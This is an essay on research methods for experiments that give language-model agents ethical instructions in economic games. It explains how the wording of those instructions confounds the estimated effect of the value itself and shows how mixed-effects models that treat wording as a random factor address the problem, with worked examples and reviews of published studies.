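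In their hypothetical example, turnout is 40% after an ordinary advertisement and 35% after a negative one when neither discusses policy. When both do, it is 50% and 39%. Half of all the advertisements discuss policy, so negativity lowers turnout by 8 points on average (halfway between 5 and 11). But only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with two thirds of the ordinary ones. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore gives turnout of 46.7% for ordinary advertisements and 36% for negative ones, a fall of 10.7 points. This overstates the effect of negativity because it includes the effect of the difference in policy content. Showing the advertisements to people at random doesn't help, because negativity and policy content are already linked in the advertisements themselves.

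Writers of ethical instructions tend to state duties as prohibitions ("Never break a promise") and utilitarian aims as goals ("Maximise total welfare"). If any prohibition makes a model more cautious, deontological agents will seem cautious whatever their duties are. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of features linked in this way, the greater use of profanity in angry reviews.

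Fong and Grimmer call this problem aliasing and distinguish it from a second problem, which is that the size of the effect may depend on what the two texts have in common, even when they differ only in the intended feature. A utilitarian and a deontological sentence might produce a large difference when both are short and none when both come at the end of a long page of rules. An experiment with one text per condition measures the difference only with that shared text. Of the 29 survey experiments that Fong and Grimmer reviewed in two leading political science journals, 97% had just one text per condition, and two thirds were open to aliasing.

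Their remedy is to write many versions. In December 2019 they asked about 2,000 people how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the United States should help protesters in Hong Kong. Some read one of 100 versions of a passage about a commitment the United States made to Hong Kong in 1992, along with other arguments. Mentioning the commitment raised support by about 5 points, and by about 3 points when they repeated the experiment in October 2020.

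Many of the texts mentioned dates, and old dates might affect people for other reasons. Because some versions had dates and others didn't, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for dates using the data they already had, and the estimates hardly changed. With a single version, they would have needed a new experiment. More recently, Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using language models to improve estimates of the effect of a feature of a text.

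Some features that accompany a value are part of it, so an experiment should not treat them as nuisances. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for the tone of a negative advertisement, since a harsh tone is part of what makes it negative. Experimenters have to make similar decisions about ethics. Prohibition is arguably part of deontology, because duties have to forbid something, so rewriting every duty as a cheerful goal would change the value. Sternness is not part of deontology, since a friendly sentence can forbid the same things.

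### Instructions that name the behaviour being scored

Sometimes the instruction uses nearly the same word as the choice the experimenter counts. Suppose the options in a prisoner's dilemma are called "cooperate" and "defect", and the prosocial instruction is "Be cooperative and care about others". An agent could choose "cooperate" because it resembles a word in its instruction. The result would confirm that the agent follows directions but show very little about how it acts when it cares about others.

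Giving the options neutral names such as "Option 1" and "Option 2" removes the shared word, but one instruction may still describe the behaviour more directly than another. In the invented experiment with promises, the agents had already promised to cooperate, so "Keep every promise you make" comes close to an order to cooperate. The utilitarian agent has to compare payoffs first. A difference in the agents' behaviour might reflect how many steps each needs to get from instruction to action.

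The prompt for GovSim's selfish newcomer has a similar problem. The ordinary rules already give every fisherman the goal of long-run income, so pursuing profit does not set the newcomer apart. Its prompt also includes "You don't care if in the future there is no fish in the lake", which comes very close to naming the measured outcome, and describes the newcomer as willing to take risks and break the rules. The four established fishers also got new text about caring for their village and its people. The drop in survival may reflect selfishness, indifference to the future, willingness to break rules, or some mixture.

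### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

Experimenters can ask people whether their paraphrases mean the same thing. The judges should see the sentences in random order, without labels, and group together those that would require the same conduct. The set should include near misses, such as a sentence about average welfare among several about total welfare, to test whether the judges separate sentences that differ in meaning.

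Agreement among judges is useful but not conclusive. They may sort by topic and group all statements about welfare together. They may also overlook small differences that affect a language model. For example, a model might associate "the greatest good" with philosophy essays and "as well off as possible" with financial advice, and the judges would have no way of knowing.

A second check is to work out which option each sentence requires in a set of test cases. These should be cases where likely readings require different options, such as a choice between villages of different sizes or a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player defects. This would catch the switch from total to average welfare and expose the ambiguity of "the greatest number". The check works less well for prosocial instructions. "Care about other people" doesn't determine how to divide $10, so the check can't establish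 whether two such sentences state the same value.

Two wordings can also pass this check when one helps the agent more than the other. An ideal agent could calculate the sustainable catch from the rules of the fishing game, so GovSim's extra sentence would not change that agent's choices, but it changed the choices of real agents a great deal. A paraphrase therefore has to satisfy the condition about facts and arguments as well as the one about choices.

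Length-matched controls address a narrower worry, that the length of an instruction affects behaviour. The experimenter can write the instructions for all values in the same number of words, or add a condition in which the agent reads an equally long text with no ethical content. If the neutral text changes behaviour as much as the utilitarian one does, the effect probably doesn't come from utilitarianism. But matching length doesn't control for other differences in wording, and padding a short sentence may add a reason or change its tone.

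Research on surveys suggests also checking whether a description changes beliefs that the researcher meant to hold constant. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. In one of their examples, people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support attacking it. Calling the country "a democracy" also affects where people think it is, so lower support for an attack could come from a belief that the country is in Europe.

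Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, in which the researcher asks about background beliefs that the treatment should not affect. An experimenter could ask each agent how many rounds there will be, or how fast the fish reproduce. If the answers differ between two supposed paraphrases, one probably conveys extra information. The test covers only the beliefs the experimenter asks about, and a model's answers may not reflect what influences its choices. Adding background details to the scenario has a similar limit. When Dafoe and colleagues tried this with people, it balanced beliefs about those details and closely related ones across the experimental conditions, but not other beliefs.

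The behaviour under study can't be used to check whether two wordings state the same value. After the invented experiment, for example, an experimenter might decide that the second utilitarian sentence isn't utilitarian because it produced so much less cooperation than the first, and drop it. If she drops every wording whose results differ from the rest, the remaining wordings will produce similar results because she selected them that way, and she will report that wording hardly matters.

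A surprising result is still a good reason to reread the text. McGuire and colleagues used people's responses to pick out the faulty dilemmas in Greene's set, but they could also point to faults in the texts. An experimenter can reasonably exclude a wording for a fault in its text if someone who hasn't seen the results would agree that the fault is there, and if she applies the same test to the wordings that gave the expected results. Setting the rules for exclusion before the first run is safer. If she doesn't, she should report the results with and without the excluded wordings.

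### Paraphrases of what population?

Even a careful set of paraphrases faces an objection from sampling theory. A pollster who interviews 1,000 voters can say which population they come from, but no list exists of all the sentences that state utilitarianism, and most of them will never be written. If the population is undefined, it is unclear what the average over all wordings means. This objection goes further than Wike and Church's complaint that researchers don't draw their words at random.

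The mixture of sentences can change the conclusion. In the invented experiment, each value had one sentence of each kind, and the promise-keepers came out 5 points more cooperative. Suppose instead that, for each value, three quarters of the sentences in the population resemble the first one and one quarter resemble the second. The utilitarian average becomes 75% and the promise-keeping average 70%, so the utilitarians are now 5 points more cooperative. The agents behave the same way under each sentence as before, so the reversal comes entirely from the mixture, and nothing in utilitarianism determines which mixture is right.

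The best reply is to define a population of wordings by stating how to produce them. Fong and Grimmer did this for descriptions of the American commitment to Hong Kong. Their versions varied in whether they named the law, the language and tense they used for the commitment, how they gave its date, and whether it protected Hong Kong's freedom, its autonomy or its right to govern itself. These rules produced a definite set of texts, and Fong and Grimmer estimated an average effect over that set. An experimenter can do the same with ethical instructions, using a template, a group of writers or a language model. Another researcher can then follow the same procedure to produce new sentences from the same population.

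If an experimenter generates the sentences by filling in a template with four slots, the average result is meaningful, but it only supports conclusions about sentences from that template. The experimenter has to argue separately that other statements of utilitarianism would have similar effects. Publishing the result for each sentence would help, because readers who think some kinds of sentence deserve more weight could recalculate the average.

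The objection also applies to experiments with only one wording. They have no defined population of wordings either, and readers can't see how the result would change with a different mixture of sentences.

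## Separating a value's effect from a wording's effect with a mixed-effects model

Suppose an experimenter draws twenty wordings for each of two values from a defined population of wordings. A mixed-effects model estimates how much the results vary between wordings of the same value and includes that variation in the margin of error for the difference between the two values. If she instead pooled all the runs for each value and compared the averages, the usual margin of error would not account for which wordings she happened to draw.

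### Building the model

Take agents that play several versions of the dictator game, and let the score for each run be the percentage of the money that the agent gives away. The model treats every score as a sum:

**score = value average + wording deviation + scenario deviation + value-by-scenario deviation + run noise**

The value average is the average amount that agents with one value give, across all the wordings and scenarios that the conclusion should cover. The value effect is the difference between the two value averages. A wording deviation is how many points one sentence raises or lowers giving, compared with the average for its value. A scenario deviation does the same for a version of the game. For example, agents with either value might give more to a poor recipient. A value-by-scenario deviation accounts for a scenario that affects one value more than the other, as when utilitarian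 agents are unusually generous in a game where each dollar is worth more to the recipient. Run noise is the variation that remains when all the texts stay the same.

Suppose a utilitarian agent gives away 40% of its money in one run. The utilitarian average might be 50%, with the wording adding 8 points, the scenario subtracting 5, the combination of utilitarianism and this scenario adding 3, and chance subtracting 16. A single run is not enough to separate these effects. But if agents with that wording give away more than the utilitarian average across many runs and scenarios, the wording is probably responsible for the difference.

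The value averages are fixed effects, so the model estimates each of them. The deviations are random effects. As Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, the model treats the sampled deviations as random draws, because a new experiment would have different ones. It assumes that they come from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates that distribution's standard deviation. For wordings, the square of this standard deviation is the wording variance.

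Most researchers fit these models with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The formula for this experiment is:

```
score ~ value + (1 | wording) + (1 + value | scenario)
```

The outcome is on the left of the tilde, `value` is the fixed effect, and the terms in brackets are the random effects. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014) explains this notation. `(1 | wording)` gives each wording a random intercept, a number added to the outcome of every run that uses it. `(1 + value | scenario)` gives each scenario a random intercept and a random slope, which is the amount by which the value effect in that scenario differs from the average. R adds the run noise automatically.

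Each wording needs its own label, such as "utilitarian-7". If the experimenter numbers the utilitarian sentences 1 to 20 and the deontological sentences 1 to 20, R will treat the two sentences numbered 7 as the same sentence.

Experiments with language models usually also need the term `(1 | wording:scenario)`, a random intercept for each combination of wording and game. A sentence may work well in one game and badly in another, so if the experimenter runs every sentence several times in every game, runs that share both a sentence and a game will resemble one another. The term accounts for this resemblance. Barr and colleagues make the equivalent point about people who see the same word repeatedly.

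With only three or four scenarios, it is better to treat them as fixed effects and write `value * scenario`, which estimates a separate value effect for each scenario. The conclusion then applies only to those scenarios.

### How large the error is

With a single scenario, the scenario terms drop out and the error is easy to calculate. Each value has W wordings, and each wording has R runs.

The average for one value contains W wording deviations, so they contribute an error with a variance of (wording variance)/W. It also contains WR runs, which contribute (run variance)/(WR). The two values have different wordings and different runs, so their errors are independent, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

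**variance of the difference = 2(wording variance)/W + 2(run variance)/(WR)**

The standard error is the square root. More runs per wording make the second term smaller and leave the first as it was.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings of the same value and 20 points across runs of the same wording. An experimenter writes one sentence for each of two values, runs each sentence 100 times and finds a difference of 12 points. If she counts only the variation between runs, the variance of the difference is 2 × 400/100 = 8 and the standard error is 2.8. The difference then looks conclusive, at more than four standard errors from zero. But variation between wordings adds 2 × 100/1 = 200 to the variance, so the true standard error is √208 = 14.4, and the difference is less than one standard error from zero.

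Her test would announce a significant difference whenever the two averages were more than about 5.5 points apart (1.96 × 2.8). If the values had no effect at all, two sentences chosen like hers would still be that far apart about 70% of the time, although the test is supposed to give a false positive 5% of the time. Extra runs make this worse:

| Runs per wording | Standard error from runs alone | True standard error | False positives in a nominal 5% test |
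|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 30% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 14.4 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 14.2 | 90% |

She could have divided the same 100 runs per value among 20 wordings, with 5 runs each. The variance of the difference would then be 2 × 100/20 + 2 × 400/100 = 18 and the standard error 4.2. A difference of 12 points would be nearly three standard errors from zero, which is reasonably good evidence that the values have different effects.

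In this example, wording accounts for a fifth of the variance between runs of the same value (100 out of 500). Statisticians call this fraction the intraclass correlation, and Lin (2026) recommends reporting it in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Even at a fifth, 100 runs of one sentence give about as much information about the value as five runs that each use a new sentence.

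Even a real value effect doesn't appear with every pair of sentences. Suppose the true average difference is 12 points. The difference would vary across new pairs of sentences with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so roughly one pair in five would show a difference in the opposite direction, however many times it was run. Two laboratories using different pairs could therefore report opposite results even if neither made a mistake in its runs.

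All of this assumes that runs are independent, which is not true when agents share a simulation. If the experimenter also wants to generalise to other scenarios, she must add the between-scenario variance of the value effect, divided by the number of scenarios. With a standard deviation of 10 points and four scenarios, that adds 25 to the variance of 18 in the example. Using more wordings would not reduce this added variance.

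### Sentence frames and random slopes

The formula `(1 | wording)` is right for nested wordings, where each sentence states only one value. A random slope for value would make no sense there. For example, "Never break a promise" is never a utilitarian instruction, so we can't compare its effect across values.

Some experimenters cross the wordings with the values instead. They write a set of sentence frames, such as "You only care about ..." and "Your sole aim in this game is ...", and complete every frame once for each value. The formula becomes:

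```
score ~ value + (1 + value | frame)
```

An example from Barr and colleagues helps explain the slope. A pet-food company wants to know which of two recipes cats eat more of. Each day for 28 days, it feeds one of seven cats one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. An ordinary test on the 56 measurements gives mild support for the second recipe. Some cats eat more at every meal, which the model represents with an intercept for each cat. This doesn't distort the comparison, because it raises their figures for both recipes. Other cats happen to prefer one recipe, which the model represents with a slope for each cat. With only seven cats, a few such preferences could create a difference that the average cat wouldn't show.

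A forceful frame may raise giving under both values, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference between them. But a frame's effect does not fully cancel if it fits one value better than the other, as "Your sole aim is ..." may suit a welfare total better than a duty. The slope variance measures how much the difference between the values varies across frames. With F frames and R runs per completed sentence, the variance of the estimated difference is (slope variance)/F + 2(run variance)/(FR). Good matching makes the slope variance small, which is the benefit Raaijmakers and colleagues had in mind when they defended matched materials.

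The slope is easy to leave out by mistake, since `(1 | frame)` looks as though it already accounts for differences between frames. Suppose there are 20 frames and 100 runs of every sentence, for 4,000 runs in total. The value effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between frames, and the run standard deviation is again 20. The true standard error is 2.3 points, but without the slope the model would estimate it at about 0.65. If there were no average value effect, the model would then give a false positive 58% of the time.

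Barr and colleagues measured this in simulated experiments with 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items, with every item appearing in both conditions. The true effect was zero on average but varied between people and between items. A model with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24, against a nominal rate of 5%. A model that ignored the items altogether gave fewer false positives than that. With random slopes for both participants and items, the rate was about 6%. Of 20 articles in one psycholinguistics journal that used mixed-effects models, six reported using only random intercepts and another six didn't say whether they had included slopes.

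By their rule, a factor needs a random slope if each unit supplies more than one observation at each level of that factor. An experimenter who runs each completed sentence only once can omit the slope, because its variation is then part of the run-to-run noise.

The same rule applies to claims about interactions, such as "utilitarian agents share more in one game but cooperate less in another". Each wording expresses only one value but appears in both games, so the model needs a random slope for game, written `(1 + game | wording)`. In simulations of a more complicated design, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports false positive rates of 10% to 24% when the corresponding slope was missing. The higher rate was for the experiment with more repetitions.

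Statisticians disagree about including every slope that the design allows. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that models with only random intercepts can produce too many false positives, but show in simulations that including every slope can lose a lot of statistical power. They would keep only the random effects that the data support. Four of these five researchers had responded to Barr's group earlier that year in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015). Barr and colleagues object that a small experiment often can't detect a real slope, so choosing slopes based on the data will sometimes remove one that matters.

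If the full model is too complicated for the software to fit, the experimenter can first remove the correlation between intercepts and slopes. This hardly changed the false-positive rate in Barr and colleagues' simulations, though they warn that the result depends on how the two conditions are coded. Coding the two values as −0.5 and 0.5 follows their practice.

Even when frames are crossed with values, each value may have only one phrase to fill them. If the experimenter writes several phrases per value, she can add `(1 | phrase)` to the model, because phrases, unlike the frames, are nested in values.

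### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many experiments record only whether the agent cooperated. Adding effects in percentage points doesn't work well for such data, because a wording that adds 15 points would take a rate of 90% to 105%. The logistic form of the model avoids this by adding effects in log-odds. An agent that cooperates in 80% of runs has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 4. A wording that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 90% only to 96%.

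```
glmer(cooperates ~ value + (1 | wording) + (1 + value | scenario),
      family = binomial)
```

This version has no separate term for run noise, because the other terms determine the probability of cooperating and each run is a random draw with that probability.

The estimated value effect describes a wording whose deviation is zero, not the average over wordings. Suppose a wording with no deviation produces cooperation 88% of the time, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The average rate over all wordings is only about 78%, because a rate of 88% can fall much further than it can rise. To get the value effect in percentage points, the experimenter should calculate the predicted rate for many wordings of each value, average the rates for each value, and subtract one average from the other.

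In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used a logistic mixed-effects model to check a well-known claim that language models do worse on school mathematics problems when the names and numbers are changed. The claim came from a study that tested 25 models on 100 problems and 50 new versions of each. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, gave each problem its own random intercept, and found that performance changed significantly for only 8. These tests varied the problems, so they don't directly measure the effect of changing instructions.

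They also noticed that the new versions contained larger numbers on average. When they added number size to the formula as a second fixed effect, it accounted for the significant result in half of the remaining cases. An experimenter could control for instruction length in the same way with `value + length + (1 | wording)`, provided that the lengths for the two values overlap. If every deontological instruction is longer than every utilitarian one, the model's estimate of how the two values differ at equal length is an extrapolation.

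Some of their fits failed to converge, meaning the software couldn't settle on an answer. They therefore drew 2,000 new samples of problems from the original 100, with replacement, and refitted the model to each. Resampling whole problems also partly makes up for the lack of a slope in their formula, which would let the effect of the change vary between problems, each of which appears in both original and new versions. Some samples include problems where the change has an unusual effect and others don't, so the spread of the estimates reflects the influence of those problems. The same method would work with wordings if there were enough of them.

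### Removing run noise from the spread between wordings

The wording variance is worth knowing for its own sake, but the observed spread between wordings overstates it, because even two sentences with the same effect would produce slightly different cooperation rates by chance.

The correction subtracts the variance that chance would produce. For example, five wordings of one value might lead to cooperation in 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80% of runs, with 100 runs per wording.

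1. The average is 50%. The squared distances from it are 900, 225, 0, 225 and 900, which add up to 2,250. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of wordings, gives an observed variance of 562.5.
2. For a rate of p percent over R runs, chance contributes a variance of p(100 − p)/R. At 20% this is 20 × 80/100 = 16, and at 50% it is 25. The average over the five wordings is 20.5.
3. Subtracting leaves 542, and its square root is about 23 points.

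The correction hardly matters here, since the standard deviation would have been about 24 points without it, but it matters a great deal when the rates are close together. If the five rates had been 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56%, the observed variance would be 22.5 and the expected noise 24.8. Subtracting the noise gives a negative number, which software reports as a wording variance of zero. An experimenter who saw only the 12-point gap between the best and worst wordings might have mistaken it for a wording effect.

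Wording may still matter when its estimated standard deviation is zero, because five wordings with 100 runs each can't rule out a true standard deviation of several points. If each wording gets a single run, variation due to wording can't be separated from noise. The test of the value effect is still valid in that case, since the spread between runs already includes both.

Noise also exaggerates how far individual wordings are from the average. In the example with a wording standard deviation of 10 and a run standard deviation of 20, the average of five runs of one sentence has a noise variance of 80, compared with a wording variance of 100. If that sentence scores 20 points above the average for its value, the best estimate of its real deviation is 20 × 100/180, or about 11 points. Mixed-effects models make this adjustment automatically. Without it, a prompt chosen because it had the highest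 raw average of twenty will probably score lower when it is used again.

### Too few wordings

With one wording per value, a mixed-effects model can't separate the value's effect from the wording's, because we can estimate only the sum of the value effect and the difference between the two wording deviations. The software may still print a result. A maximum-likelihood fit will typically set the wording variance to zero, which brings the standard error back to 2.8.

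Two or three wordings per value are enough to estimate the standard deviation between wordings, but only very imprecisely. Suppose the estimate is 10 points and run noise is negligible. With two wordings per value, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 5 to 63 points. With three, it runs from about 6 to 29.

A test has to allow for this uncertainty through its degrees of freedom, which count the independent pieces of information about the variance. When every wording has the same number of runs, the mixed-effects model for one scenario is equivalent to averaging the runs for each wording and comparing the two sets of averages with an ordinary t-test. That test has 2(W − 1) degrees of freedom for W wordings per value. With two wordings per value, it has 2 degrees of freedom, and the difference must be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant.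 With 20 wordings, the threshold falls to 2.02, close to the familiar 1.96.

In the invented experiment with promises, which had two sentences per value, the promise-keepers cooperated 5 points more on average, with a standard error of 14 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 56 points less cooperative to 66 points more, so we can conclude almost nothing about the two values from the 400 runs.

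When the design is unbalanced, the degrees of freedom have no exact value, so R users generally rely on the Satterthwaite or Kenward–Roger approximation. Treating the test statistic as if it came from a very large sample is less safe. In Barr and colleagues' simulations with different items in each condition, doing so gave 8.6% false positives with 12 items and 6.5% with 24. The Psychonomic Society's *Putting p's into lmer*, a summary of simulations by Steven Luke, reports that the common methods perform similarly, with false positive rates of up to 8%. All of these rates are far below the 70% that results from ignoring wording.

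A single unusual wording can also dominate the estimate. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) put questions about 20 brands to three AI services in eight languages and had a program score the tone of the answers. Language accounted for 26% of the variance in the scores. The figure dropped to 5% when he removed English, but was 27 or 28% when he removed any other language. The scoring program may have treated English differently, so the result doesn't show that the answers themselves differed. Either way, eight levels of the random factor were too few to keep one from dominating the estimate. Refitting the model without each wording in turn is an easy way to check for this.

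Bayesian models are another way to deal with small samples. The experimenter states in advance, as a prior distribution, which values of the wording standard deviation she considers plausible, and the model combines this with the data. A prior based on earlier paraphrase experiments in the same game can rule out absurd estimates such as 63 points.

With one wording per value, though, the estimate of how much results vary between wordings comes entirely from the prior. Suppose the experimenter finds a 12-point difference with 100 runs per sentence. If she assumes a wording standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 4, and the value effect looks well established. If she assumes 10 points, the standard error is 14.4, and she has little evidence of an effect. She can't use the data to choose between these assumptions. The mixed-effects model at least makes her assumption explicit,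 so readers can dispute it, whereas the ordinary analysis implicitly assumes a standard deviation of zero. With three or four wordings per value, she should report the result under both a narrow prior and a wide one.

### Values with different wording variance

So far, both values have had the same wording variance, which may be unrealistic. Paraphrases of "Care about other people" leave more to interpret than paraphrases of "Maximise the total payoff", so they may well produce more varied behaviour.

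He and Lee (2022) studied unequal variances in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*. In the data they reanalysed, 26 people judged whether the names of insects and fruits matched the word "good". A model with one variance for all the words put it at 0.22 on the log-odds scale. When they allowed two variances, they got 0.05 for insects and 0.75 for fruits. For two values, their approach would look like this, where `util` and `duty` are 1 for wordings of that value and 0 otherwise:

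```
cooperates ~ value + (0 + util | wording) + (0 + duty | wording)
```

In their simulations, ignoring the inequality mainly reduced the chance of detecting a real effect. With 25 participants, 24 words per category and a medium-sized effect, the model with one variance detected it 37% of the time and the model with two variances 49%. False positives rose only slightly.

Their simulated experiments always had the same number of words in each category, which probably protected them from errors caused by pooling unequal variances. Suppose the wording standard deviation is 5 points for one value and 15 for the other, with run noise small enough to ignore. With 20 wordings each, a single pooled variance gives the correct standard error of 3.5, because it overstates one value's variance by as much as it understates the other's. But with 30 wordings for the first value and 10 for the second,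 the true standard error is 4.8, while the pooled model gives about 3.1. Writing equal numbers of wordings is therefore sensible even if the experimenter plans to estimate two variances, which takes more wordings than estimating one.

A difference in wording variance between two values may also be a finding. Agents might behave in much the same way under every utilitarian sentence but very differently under different statements of care. A developer who wants predictable behaviour would want to know this, even if the two averages were equal.

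### Shares of variance in a creativity task

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, applied a model of this kind to real output. They asked 12 language models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each combination. A scoring program rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. They treated language model and prompt as random factors and divided up the variance:

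| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For the same prompts and answers, the prompt's share of the variance was 36% for one outcome and 4% for the other. An experimenter who measures the wording variance in how much agents share therefore can't assume that it is the same for how often they lie.

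The 36% share includes the effects of more than paraphrasing. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as giving an example, suggesting fields to think about, or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. These resemble different values more than different wordings of one value. Four others made only minor changes to the baseline, through rephrasing, formatting, reordering and spelling mistakes, and Haase and colleagues found that they performed on a par with it. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the variance between the baseline and these four variants at about a seventh of the variance between all ten prompts.

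The rephrased prompt scored higher than the baseline in all twelve language models, by 0.14 points on average. But it included a request for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", which the opening of the baseline lacked. That request counts as added information under the standard for paraphrases set out earlier, so even this small difference in scores may not be an effect of wording alone.

Haase and colleagues warn mainly about using too few runs, rather than too few wordings. Researchers who compare prompts often run each prompt only once, which makes random variation between runs look like an effect of the prompt. A mixed-effects model handles both problems, but it needs repeated runs to estimate the variance between runs and several wordings to estimate the variance between wordings. A task about plastic bottles can't provide the wording variance for ethical instructions, so that estimate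 has to come from experiments that reword those instructions.

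## Experiments that separate wording from ethical instruction

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have sampled many paraphrases of a utilitarian, deontological or prosocial instruction and treated them as a random factor. One may exist, since researchers often print their instructions only in an appendix and don't mention them in the summary. But experimenters apparently still lack the estimate they most need, which is how much results vary with the wording of a stated ethical objective.

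Two older experiments each did part of what is needed to separate wording from ethical instruction. Phelps and Russell wrote several texts for each value but left the texts out of their statistical model. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024), in *TRIAGE*, treated a text as a random factor, but that text described the agent's task rather than its ethical objective. Several newer experiments also use more than one text per value, though for other purposes.

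### Recent experiments with several texts

The simplest way to vary the words for a value is to change one adjective. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model divides $100 in the dictator game after reading that it is "a generous decision maker". Other versions of the sentence use "prosocial" instead, and the selfish versions use either "selfish" or "egoistic". The rest of the prompt stays the same, so a difference in results between "generous" and "prosocial" would have to come from the adjective. But the two adjectives may not state quite the same value. In a game about giving money away, "generous" nearly names the behaviour the experimenter measures, while "prosocial" is a technical word that doesn't refer specifically to giving.

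*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses five texts that instruct a model to be altruistic to build an activation vector, a direction in the model's internal calculations that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change its behaviour. Using five texts makes the vector less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, but doesn't show how large those quirks are. The texts also differ in what they instruct the model to do. One tells it to help others at a cost to itself. Another tells it to recommend whatever most benefits other people, regardless of the cost to the person taking the action, so someone other than the model gives up the time and money.

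*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares an instruction that only names an ethical framework with one that also defines it. The definition adds information, so the two instructions are not paraphrases. The paper also places the instruction either before or after the situation, which changes the order of the prompt but not its wording. An evaluator model scores every answer for both competing frameworks. This is a useful precaution because an instruction that merely made the answers sound more moral would probably raise both scores, while one that conveyed a single framework should raise that framework's score more than the other.

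The cleanest rewording is in *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), where a model decides how much of $100 to share with an anonymous coworker. The prompt consists of sentences about a personality trait, such as agreeableness. The researchers reorder these sentences and report the standard deviation of the payout across the orders. Reordering adds no facts or arguments, so the prompts are close to true paraphrases. However, they describe a personality rather than an ethical aim, and the standard deviation across orders of the same sentences is little guide to how the payout would vary with sentences someone else wrote. Backmann and colleagues also tried paraphrases, but they reworded the whole prompt, and their agents had no stated objective to reword.

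A mixed-effects model can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of an instruction if it has no term for the wording. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested agents in the ultimatum game, a dictator game where the recipient can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. The researchers gave the agents different beliefs, such as a belief in fairness, and ran ten simulations for each of 270 combinations of language model, reasoning method and belief. As a check, they fitted a model with a random intercept for each combination. The effects of the beliefs largely remained, but several differences between language models were no longer significant. The random intercepts account for similarity among the ten simulations within a combination. But if every combination with a given belief uses the same text to state it,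 the estimated effect of the belief still includes any effect of that text's wording.

Philosophy Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Benedict Brady, gives current models 100 everyday dilemmas, with or without a system prompt that steers them towards deontology or consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter, of which utilitarianism is one form). According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, deontological prompts made the models much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments, while consequentialist prompts had a weaker effect. The difference could come from the theories themselves or from how developers train their models. It could also arise because the deontological prompt was sterner or clearer, and only comparing several prompts for each theory could rule that out.

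### Phelps and Russell's fifteen roles

Phelps and Russell tested whether language models can behave like a selfish or altruistic character when given a description of one. They wrote three descriptions of each stance so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing. The models were three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The experiment had four stances (altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive) and a control group. The selfish agents were a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician. The altruistic agents were a selfless philanthropist, a compassionate social worker and a devoted environmentalist. The control texts were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank text.

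These are different characters more than different wordings of one value. The environmentalist, for example, is committed to protecting the planet for future generations, even when that takes personal sacrifice. That commitment doesn't require it to share money with an investment partner. If the environmentalist gave less than the philanthropist, the difference could come from the wording or from the cause each one supports.

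The agents played the dictator game once and the prisoner's dilemma for six rounds. The options had neutral names, such as "Project One" and "Project Two". Phelps and Russell also randomly varied surface features of the prompt, including the order of the options, the partner's pronoun and the use of capital letters. They paired each role description with 30 random combinations of these features and called each pairing a participant, for a total of 450, or 90 per stance.

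The prompt gave altruistic agents a goal that conflicted with their role. In the prisoner's dilemma, every agent read that the object was to earn as much money as possible. In the dictator game, the object was "to earn money for yourself". The prompt also told agents to make decisions consistent with their role, so altruists had to work out which instruction took priority. The experiments therefore measured the effect of altruism when agents were also told to make money.

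Averaged over everything else, the results were:

| Stance | Cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma | Share of the money given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The statistical model of the prisoner's dilemma gives odds ratios, which compare each stance's odds of cooperating with the control group's. For the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, facing a partner who always defected, the ratio was 1.53 for altruistic agents, 0.49 for selfish ones and 0.44 for competitive ones. The control group's predicted cooperation rate was about 38%, so these ratios correspond to rates of about 49%, 23% and 21%. (Phelps and Russell name a different reference partner, one who defects first and then copies the agent's last move. Their own pairwise comparisons match these ratios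 only if the partner always defected.)

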